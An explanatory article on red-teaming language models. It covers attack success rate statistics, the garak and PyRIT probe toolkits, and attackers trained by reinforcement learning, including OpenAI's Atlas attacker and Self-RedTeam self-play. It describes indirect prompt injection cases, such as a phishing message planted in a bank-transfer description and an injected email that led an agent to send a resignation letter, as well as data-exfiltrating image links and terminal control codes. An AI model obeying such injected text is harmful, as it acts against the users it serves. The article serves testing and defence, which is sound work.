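# Testing language models with attackers trained by reinforcement learning and with hand-built probe libraries

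## How language models are tested with hostile inputs

Adversarial testing of a language model means sending it inputs designed to make it misbehave and counting how often it does. Practitioners also call this red teaming, a name that came to AI from military exercises by way of computer security. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and many teams that build products on top of a model run them too.

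Suppose a team is about to open a chatbot to a bank's customers. The team has tried ordinary questions and likes the answers, but it doesn't yet know how the chatbot behaves when somebody tries to make it fail. Skilled people can learn a lot about this by hand. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a security researcher, Inti De Ceukelaire, who spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) without running an automated scanner. But somebody has to test again each time the bank rewords its instructions to the chatbot or the supplier updates the model, so there is interest in automating the work. One approach replays a library of attacks that people wrote and sorted by type. Another trains a second language model to find inputs that make the first one fail.

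### The parts of a test

Both approaches share the same parts. The tester starts with a goal, which is a particular failure to provoke, such as a bank's chatbot revealing another customer's balance. An attack is an input or series of inputs meant to cause that failure. The target model responds to the attack, and a judge decides whether the response achieves the goal. The tester then adds up the judge's decisions into a score.

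In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a chain of random draws: the attacker draws an attack for the goal, the target draws an answer to the attack, and the judge returns 1 or 0. A language model usually picks each next word at random, favoring the more probable words, so it can refuse an input on one try and comply with the same input on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

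The tester makes choices at each of these steps, and those choices affect the score. The goals, for example, may include requests that a model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the ten goals about political activities in a published set of 160 "harmful" requests. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly fine in two. A model still loses points for answering those two. The target includes the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation) as well as the model. The judge, whether a keyword rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, only approximates the standard the tester cares about, and two judges can disagree about the same answer.

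Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate is a property of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) taken together, rather than of the model alone. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

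A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training should prevent, such as advice on making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complains that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's definition, an injection requires an application that combines the developer's trusted text with untrusted text from another source.

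*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) divides injections by where the untrusted text comes from. In a direct injection, the user types the text, hoping to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page, a document or a software tool's output.

Indirect attacks are the less obvious danger for a bank. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote hostile text in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a phishing message. This account comes from Vissers and Van hamme themselves, whose firm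 sells this kind of security work. The customer was the victim and had done nothing unusual, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

The distinction also affects the judge's task. An injection often aims at an action, which a program can check for, while a jailbreak usually aims at content, so somebody or something has to decide whether that content is harmful. Researchers don't consistently follow the distinction when they label attacks, though. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a widely used open-source probe library, lists well-known jailbreak prompts among the options for testing prompt injection. A reader comparing two "prompt injection" scores should therefore check what the testers sent.

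### What counts as robust

Wallace and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as preserving intended behaviour under malicious inputs. Conversational robustness here means that a chatbot keeps to its intended behaviour when a user phrases a request in a hostile way, when hostile content reaches it from another source, and when the pressure continues over several turns of a conversation.

The definition should include repeated turns because a model that refuses a request at first can still give harmful help later in the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests on election misuse. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of harmful requests sent as a single message, and appropriately in 90% of the longer adversarial conversations. The tests use different measures, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns.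 In one of the longer conversations, a user kept reframing a request for a roster of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could build one.

A model can also depart from its intended behaviour by refusing too much. A chatbot that refused everything would withstand every attack but be useless, so a fair test also checks that the model still helps with ordinary requests. Only the developer can say what behaviour was intended, and as Derczynski and colleagues point out, a failure in one context may not be a failure in another. For example, a chatbot for novelists and a chatbot for bank customers should respond differently to a request for a convincing villain.

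The definition uses the word "system" because the bank deploys a model together with a system prompt, filters that inspect inputs and outputs, and tools that let the chatbot look up an account or send an email. Tools widen the range of possible damage. Heaton recounts several flaws, including a feature for emailing chat transcripts that an attacker could use to send phishing mail from the company's own address. Filters usually reduce the damage, but they can also make it hard to tell what a test measured.

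In a coding test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that 9.26% of injection attempts succeeded, and that adding a filter on tool results cut the figure to 2.05%. In both cases, another safeguard was passing risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the added filter, the older model served 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the 9.26% figure mostly reflects the older model's behavior. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

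### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR. If the tester sends $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the target returns answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 otherwise. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the judge into the formula on purpose: swap the judge, keep every attack and answer the same, and the ASR can still change.

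Attackers can usually try again. So testers also report ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $n$ goals and $k$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\,\max_{1\le t\le k} J(x_{g,t},\, y_{g,t}).$$

The maximum score across attempts is 1 if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.05, ten attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, so at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A tester could therefore report the same target as 5% vulnerable per attempt or 40% vulnerable over ten attempts.

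Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The higher-scoring method got 392 answers per goal, while the older one got only one. If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

Simply repeating a harmful request can also work as an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2-7B, a small open model, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without disguising them. A language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, so a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that the model will still refuse on the hundredth.

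The 40% in the worked example depends on an assumption that real tests violate in at least two ways. First, goals differ in difficulty. If half the goals succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but ASR@10 is half of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 33%. If one goal in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR@k stays at 5% however large k is. Results in the coding test on Fable 5.1 were similarly uneven. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and never succeeded in nine of them. If every attempt had carried an independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in any given scenario would have been less than one in a hundred million.

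Feng and colleagues turn this variation into a forecasting method. They let the per-attempt probability vary across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive that for a large number of attempts

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k \approx 1 - C\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of the curve. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals are close to unbreakable and the score climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per goal they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error under two percentage points, against about twelve for a simpler baseline. They also found that rankings can flip. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations of the text did worse than a rival method, ADV-LLM, on one attempt and better by fifteen.

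The attempts on a single goal may also depend on one another. If the temperature is zero and the input never changes, a hundred attempts will be nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment with this defect and recommends counting how many distinct answers the attempts produced. If each new attempt instead draws on the last refusal, the chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next.

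### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is an input that the tester fixes before the test. An adaptive attack uses the target's answers to reword the input or to guide a search for a more effective one.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker model. Using the same model with fixed weights and the same number of queries, they compared independent attempts with sequential attempts that had access to earlier results. The sequential attempts had a higher attack success rate (ASR), and the advantage was clearest when the number of queries was large.

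Whether an attack is static or adaptive is a separate question from whether it was written by hand or produced by training. For example, a library can store a string that an optimiser found and reuse it as a static attack. For its browser tests, Anthropic took attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them on newer models. Any that succeeded had transferred, meaning that they worked on a target they were not developed against. The attacker in the coding test is partly static and partly adaptive. Gray Swan, the security company that built it, trained it against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then froze its weights and ran it on the new models, where it could still refine its attacks. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact scenario or make 200 attempts unnoticed.

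### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy* by trial and reward. A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each *action* $a$ in a situation $s$. Its adjustable numbers $\theta$ are, for a language model, the weights. For an attacker model, the situation is the goal plus anything the target has answered so far, and the action is the text of the attack. Each action earns a *reward* $r$, in the simplest case the judge's 1 or 0, and training seeks the weights that maximize the average reward. A basic *update* after one attempt is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes the action more probable and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A successful attack becomes more likely, while a failed one, with $r = 0$, changes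 nothing. (Practical algorithms usually subtract an average reward, so that worse-than-average attempts become less likely.) An attacker that never succeeds learns nothing. Because the judge supplies the reward, the update also reinforces attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

### Three views of automation

People who want to automate this work disagree about which parts should stay fixed. Supporters of probe libraries would fix the attacks. Experts write each one to target a named weakness, and anyone can run the same collection against new chatbots. Derczynski and colleagues argue for this approach but concede that a fixed plan is brittle and covers little of what people could type. Wallace and colleagues would let the attacker change through reinforcement learning, because defenders soon overfit to any limited set of attacks. In a middle approach, a search procedure or an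 ordinary language model with suitable instructions uses feedback to select, combine and revise attacks that people wrote, without any training of the attacker.

The disagreement is partly about which failures each method can find, and partly about whether a second tester would get the same result and who could afford to run the test. It also covers long conversations, since a script can't respond to the chatbot's last answer. How to interpret a low score matters most to the bank's team. If no attack in a library works, the chatbot may be robust, or it may only be robust to attacks that its makers had already seen.

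## The case for hand-built probe libraries

When Derczynski and colleagues described garak in 2024, there were already many published attacks on language models. But a security team that wanted to try one on its own chatbot usually had to rework a researcher's code, and many such teams had little experience with AI. garak puts the attacks in one free program that can run them against any target that accepts and returns text. Its makers compare it with Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies, and with Metasploit, a shared collection of working exploits for ordinary software.

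On the project's website, Derczynski and colleagues say they want to "lift the LLM security poverty line". *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is written for the kind of team they have in mind, one that has just released an internal chatbot and wants to use its existing hardware to find out whether anyone can jailbreak the chatbot.

### One probe from request to report

A harmless probe is enough to show how the parts of a scan fit together. This one checks whether a model invents software packages.

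Programmers usually import packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Language models sometimes write code that imports a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next person who gets the same suggestion may install it.

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) summarises a trial in which the researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which invented package names recurred. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of those names, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem across several programming languages and suggested defences. Three of garak's authors worked on that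 paper.

To run the probe, the tester first tells garak what to scan. Garak's *generator* connects it to the target, which can be a model on the tester's computer, a model behind a commercial interface, or the bank's finished chatbot. Only a scan of the finished chatbot includes the system prompt and filters that customers will encounter.

The *probe* then sends its prompts. garak's package probe has versions for seven programming languages, and each one asks the target for code. These requests break no rule, so safety training has little effect on the answers. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt because the answers vary.

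The tester can also add a *buff*, garak's name for an optional step that changes prompts before garak sends them. A buff might paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt. Paraphrasing the package probe's prompts would show whether the invented names depend on how the user words the question.

Next, a *detector* checks each answer. By default, garak runs each probe with the detectors that the probe's author listed. The package detector pulls the imported names out of the code and looks them up in a saved copy of the registry's list. If a name isn't there, the answer counts as a hit.

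Anyone can check that rule by hand, but its accuracy depends on the age of the list. garak's documentation gives two dates for the default Python list, December 2021 in the text and October 2024 in the settings. A real package newer than the list counts as invented. The error a programmer would most want to know about is the reverse, where an invented name counts as real because an attacker registered it before the list's date.

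In the last step, garak reports the results. If the probe sent 100 prompts and got 500 answers, 40 of which imported an unknown package, the report would show 460 passes out of 500 and a failure rate of 8%. garak also logs every prompt, answer and verdict, so that an auditor can see what the tester sent. It copies the failures into a separate "hit log". Derczynski and colleagues print extracts from the 11,426-entry hit log of one scan of GPT-3.5.

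The 8% means little by itself. In garak's *FAQ*, the maintainers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, they explain, but scores from different probes have no common scale. garak therefore also compares the target with a set of recent models. garak's *Calibration* defines the comparison for each pair of probe and detector as, in effect,

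$$z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $p$ is the target's pass rate (one minus the ASR), and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates in the reference set. If the reference models pass 85% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five points, a target that passes 92% of the time gets a $z$ of 1.4, which is well above average. The target can still get a good $z$ with a poor pass rate if all the reference models do badly too. The maintainers also prefer reference models with open weights because they are easier to test, so a good $z$ needn't mean that the target compares well with the leading closed models.

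Derczynski and colleagues want garak to help people discover weaknesses and decide what to do about them. They think using it as a benchmark would be pointless. The case for probe libraries is therefore mostly that they help people find and fix faults, and it doesn't depend on how well the scores measure overall security.

### What the library contains

garak's package page lists version 0.18.0 as the current release in early December 2026, with more than 190 probes. The probes come in modules, or families, and the page gives 26 of these as examples, in seven groups.

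| Group | Examples of what the probes try |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Role-play and invented personas |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in encoded text or in a document |
| Data leakage | Getting the target to repeat training data or its system prompt |
| Harmful content | Slurs, toxic text, code for malware |
| Misinformation and hallucination | False claims, faulty reasoning, invented packages |
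| Attacks on downstream systems | Terminal control codes, links that carry data out |
| Agents and multimodal | Misuse of software tools, attacks in images or audio |

Most of the early probes used a fixed list of prompts. The package page now describes a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. Contributors can, for example, write a probe that builds its prompts from templates during the scan.

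The default scan includes one adaptive probe, atkgen. It uses a small attacker model that garak's makers trained to imitate the human side of conversations in which people had got a chatbot to say something toxic. The attacker reads the target's latest answer and writes a reply meant to push the target towards toxic language. In the original tests it got toxic text from all seven targets, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. These results show that the method can work, but not how current models would do, because the targets are now several generations old.

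Another garak probe, GOAT, gives a general-purpose language model a goal and a list of persuasion techniques written by people. After each answer, this attacker model comments on what happened, picks an approach and writes the next message, for up to five turns by default. Agent Breaker, a probe for chatbots that can use tools, uses a model to analyze what each tool does and look for ways to misuse it. Each attempt starts a new conversation but draws on the failures of earlier attempts, according to garak's documentation.

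GOAT and Agent Breaker are off by default in garak's mid-2026 documentation, so if a supplier tells the bank that its model "passed garak", the bank should ask which probes ran. A module's name doesn't always show how its probes work. For example, the adaptive_attacks module is named after a research paper, but it uses only templates, according to garak's documentation.

With these attackers, garak no longer only replays old prompts, but none of them learns by reinforcement learning. The attacker in atkgen imitates successful conversations, and the other two probes use an ordinary language model with written instructions.

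### Two other modular designs

PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, puts more emphasis on the transformation step. A PyRIT *converter* takes a prompt and returns a changed version, for example in another language, tone or encoding, and the tester can chain several converters together. A *scorer* judges the answer, either as a yes or no or on a scale. It may be a text match, a classifier, or a language model with a written rubric. The tester can keep the goal and the scorer fixed and change only the converters to learn which transformation affected the result. Developers also adapt attacks from one toolkit for use in another. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*, for example, describes encoding tests in PyRIT modelled on garak's.

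Doumbouya and colleagues took composition further in *h4rm3l* (2024), which introduces a small programming language for jailbreaks. Each attack in it is a sequence of text transformations with adjustable settings. If $g$ is the plain request and $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the transformations, the attack is

$$x = f_m(\cdots f_2(f_1(g))).$$

A few transformations can be combined into many attacks. With 20 transformations, there are $20 + 20^2 + 20^3 = 8{,}420$ sequences of length one to three, counting repeats and different orders. Many will be useless, for example because a second encoding makes the request unreadable to the target, but each is a short program that a person can read, change and run again.

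garak's maintainers are moving in a similar direction. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental feature that separates an attack's technique from its "intent", meaning the behaviour it tries to produce. A tester can then try one role-play technique on many kinds of forbidden request, or many techniques on one request. The design also calls for checking what the target does when someone simply asks, with no technique at all. Without that check, a tester might credit a disguise with a success that the plain request would have had anyway. As of July 2026 the maintainers called the feature incomplete.

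### What fixed attacks are good for

A failed probe gives the bank's team a better idea of what is wrong with its chatbot than a low overall score does. According to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, each probe looks for a single kind of vulnerability. Contributors also have to state the probe's goal, cite a source for the attack and name a detector. They tag the probe with categories from public lists such as the Top 10 risks published by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

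Once a probe has named a failure, the fix is sometimes fairly obvious. If a coding assistant invents packages, its developers can check every name against an approved list before installing anything. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, even when the type of attack is known, because blocking one role-play prompt does little to stop the next variation. A better fix may require retraining the model or adding a filter. This argument for hand-built libraries is therefore strongest for faults that ordinary software can catch.

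Those faults can be serious even when the text looks harmless. A terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, treats certain character sequences as instructions instead of text to display. If a chatbot's answer contains these control codes and an administrator opens the log in a terminal, the terminal may execute them. Garak's *Writing a Probe* lists crashing the machine and installing software among the possible effects.

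An attacker may also get the chatbot to write an image link with part of the conversation inside the web address. When the customer's chat window loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. A classifier that looks for hate speech or weapons advice would probably not flag the link, the control codes or Python code that imports an invented package. Somebody has to know about each of these problems before anyone can test for it, and a probe lets other testers use that knowledge.

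Fixed inputs also let a team test the effects of a change. Software developers routinely do this through regression testing, in which they rerun old tests after altering a program to see whether they have broken something that used to work. The bank's team can do the same when it rewords the chatbot's instructions. Suppose a probe recorded 2 failures in 250 answers before the change and 40 in 250 afterwards. The prompts were the same both times, so harder attacks can't explain the increase. Chance variation in the target's answers could explain a small increase, but hardly one of that size.

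Upgrades need this kind of check as much as cosmetic edits do, because a better model can be easier to attack in some respects. garak's package page compares scans of an early ChatGPT model and an older GPT-3 variant, using attacks hidden in encoded text. The older model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. The newer one was much more susceptible, probably because it was better at decoding the text and so could follow the hidden instructions.

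A probe needs enough prompts for such comparisons to mean anything, and the maintainers treat thirty as a reasonable minimum for new contributions. That is still quite a small number. If a probe sends thirty prompts, gets one answer to each and records no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9.5%, since $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$. (This treats the prompts as a random sample of the attacks that matter, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

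Finally, an open library lets a regulator or customer read the prompts and the detector's rule, dispute either one, and contribute probes. The maintainers accept a probe if it is new, if a study or experiment shows that it works, and if it has enough varied prompts. They reject near-duplicates because every probe makes everyone's scans slower and more expensive. Other projects build on the library. 0DIN's scanner, for example, includes garak's community probes and lets users connect their own sources.

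### How organisations use scans

NVIDIA, which backs garak, uses it on its own models. The model card for Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, a large open model from 2024, lists garak as one of three methods of adversarial testing, along with a content-safety dataset and human red teaming. NVIDIA also sells NeMo Auditor, a product that runs its audits with garak (NVIDIA, *View Probes and Other Plugins*).

Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems inside companies, has built a testing harness on top of garak. Red Hat AI 3.4 includes it as a technology preview, meaning an early version. A customer can start the harness with a single command from another program. It then generates test cases, tries to jailbreak the model and checks whether the protective filters work. Because no one has to coordinate the steps by hand, a company can repeat the test whenever a model changes.

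Red Hat presents this as a way for teams without deep security expertise to test continuously, but it is describing its own product and gives no figures for how many flaws the scans have found. Derczynski and colleagues are more cautious about scanning without experts. They intend garak to be part of an assessment by people, because nobody can list every vulnerability of even one model and automatic detectors make mistakes.

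### When published probes go stale

The main objection to a public probe library is that model developers can read it. They can train a model to refuse the exact prompts in the library, or do so by accident when their web crawlers collect pages that contain the prompts. The model's score then improves, but the model doesn't become much harder to attack.

Derczynski and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling the problem dataset "rot". As developers fix whatever a test set contains, less of it represents the attacks that people use. Suppose a probe has 100 prompts, and developers have trained every recent model to refuse 90 of them. If a target fails on five of the other ten, the report shows a 95% pass rate, although half of the attacks that still matter succeed. They conclude that prompt datasets are "not a sustainable route" for measuring toxicity over the long term.

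Some probes should stay useful longer than others. A developer can train a model to recognise a famous jailbreak prompt, but a model trained on the package probe's questions can still name packages that don't exist. The part of that probe that goes out of date is its detector's list of packages.

The maintainers reply that the library keeps changing. They write in garak's user guide that contributors constantly add probes and sharpen existing ones, so that "the same target's scores in a garak run will gradually decrease". Testers can also train the attacker model in atkgen on each scan's hit log, so that it learns from attacks that worked recently. And they can have garak run search methods that generate new attack strings.

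This is a good answer to the charge that garak is frozen, but it weakens the regression-testing argument. If the bank scans its chatbot in March and again in September with a newer version of garak, a lower score may reflect the new probes rather than a weaker chatbot. The team can avoid this problem by running two scans, one with the old version to measure the effect of its own changes and one with the latest version to look for new problems.

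The library will also always trail the people who invent attacks, because the maintainers accept a probe only after somebody has shown that the attack works. Retraining the attacker model on hit logs is of limited help, because the model learns from attacks that garak already had. Even its original training conversations were "somewhat stale", as Derczynski and colleagues admit, since developers had long used the same public dataset to make their models safer.

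An outdated probe can still catch a mistake. If the bank moves to a cheaper model or retrains its current one on customer emails, a jailbreak from 2023 could start working again, and the team will want to know before its customers find out.

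## The case for attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A probe library can only include attacks that somebody has already invented. Supporters of reinforcement learning hope that a trained attacker will find new ones itself.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) started this line of work at DeepMind with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They looked for questions that would make a chatbot say something offensive. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive remarks. They required well-formed questions because earlier automated searches had often produced nonsense, which is little help in finding the failures that ordinary users might encounter.

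The researchers first asked the attacker for a list of questions without training it. Of its half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone writing a question by hand. They then trained the attacker to imitate its successful questions, and after that trained it further by reinforcement learning. The most aggressive version got an offensive reply to more than 40% of its questions.

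That version was less useful than its score suggests. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, because asking the chatbot about being invisible tended to work and the attacker had largely stopped trying anything else. A developer would have kept finding the same weakness. This problem, called diversity collapse, remains the main worry about trained attackers.

Another version, which Perez and colleagues kept closer to its starting point, did better. Its questions were about as effective, and about as varied in wording, as those of paid human adversaries in an existing dataset. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues think this difference shows that manual and automatic testing complement each other by finding different failures.

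### The training objective

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual objective for training an attacker. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the attacker $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is an attack, $y$ is the target $p$'s answer to it, and $R(y)$ is the judge's score for how bad the answer is. The second term compares the attacker with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

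$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

which is zero if the attacker still writes exactly as the starting model would. It grows as the attacker comes to favour texts that the starting model would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Perez and colleagues weighted the two terms in a slightly different way, but the trade-off is the same.

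The reward term discourages the attacker from continuing to write fluent questions that elicit no harmful replies. The KL penalty keeps it from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. Perez and colleagues also added the penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single successful attack.

A small example shows how the penalty preserves variety. Suppose that attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 80%, and that the starting model is equally likely to write either one. Without a penalty, the best policy is to send A every time, since every B gives up a tenth of a success on average. With the penalty, the best policy is

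$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $R(x)$ is the average reward for attack $x$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A over B are $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, so the attacker still sends B 27% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it sends B 45% of the time.

However, the penalty is large for an attack that the starting model would almost never write, even if the attack always works, and such strange attacks may be the ones a tester most wants to see. The penalty only encourages the attacker to resemble its starting model, which isn't quite the same as encouraging variety.

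The judge matters more in reinforcement learning than the detector does in a scan, where a missed failure makes only one result wrong. If the judge misses the same kind of failure throughout training, the attacks that cause it earn no reward, and the attacker learns to stop trying them. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms, since people can recheck the alarms.

### Learning from a group of attacks

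In the basic update, a success adds the same push whether the goal was easy or hard. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems, takes the difficulty into account. The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, and the algorithm compares each attack's reward with the rewards of the others. For a group of $G$ attacks with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the *advantage* of attack $i$ is

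$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for rewards of 1 and 0. The update uses the advantage instead of the plain reward, so a negative advantage makes an attack less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks on one goal and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each successful attack gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each failed one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives the following.

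| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no signal | – |

A rare success on a hard goal therefore counts for much more than a routine success on an easy one. Older algorithms get a similar effect by training a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. But it usually needs many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

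If all eight attacks in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from that group. This is a serious obstacle against a strong target. An attacker that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight in $0.99^8$, or about 92%, of its groups. One that succeeds on 10% of its attempts can learn from more than half of its groups.

Training therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, or good seeds, which are example requests or attacks that the attacker can rework. Perez and colleagues began reinforcement learning with the version that had already learned to imitate successful questions. A graded reward also helps. If the judge scores a flat refusal 0 and a half-helpful answer 0.3, the attacker can still learn from the differences within a group that has no full success.

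The signal also disappears when all eight attacks succeed, so training stops changing an attacker that always beats its target, however repetitive its attacks have become.

### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early use of an RL-trained attacker on a released product. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used the attacker to find indirect prompt injections that worked on Atlas.

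OpenAI wanted to find attacks that could get an agent to send a message or make a bank transfer. Such attacks can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker may not learn until the end whether it has succeeded. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can train an attacker using only that final result. The company also expected the attacker to improve as the underlying models improved, and extra computing power could let it search for longer.

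OpenAI's attacker could test drafts of an attack in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returned the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the draft. Outsiders can't see that reasoning. OpenAI gave its attacker this advantage deliberately, because it wanted to find attacks before anyone else did.

In one attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that hadn't come up in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and the company retrained the browser agent on them. OpenAI published no success rates, so these examples show that the method can find serious failures but not how often it does. The company compares prompt injection to scams and says the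 problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can find one weakness and exploit it until training ends. In self-play, the target also trains, so an attack stops earning reward once the target learns to resist it, and the attacker has to find a different one.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. In each round, the model rewrites a plain request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. It can reason before it writes in either role, and its reasoning in one role is hidden from the other. A separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

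Half of the plain requests are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look suspicious, and it scores if the defender refuses one. Without this rule the defender could win by refusing everything.

The design comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches such an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

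Suppose a harmful answer gives the defender a negative score and a plain refusal gives it zero. The defender could always refuse, so at equilibrium its average score must be at least zero. If some prompt still got a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's average below zero. That would be a better strategy for the attacker, so the pair can't have been at equilibrium.

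In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge, so a harmful answer that the judge misses doesn't count against the defender. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The proof is better read as a reason to train both attacker and defender than as a guarantee about any model the training produces.

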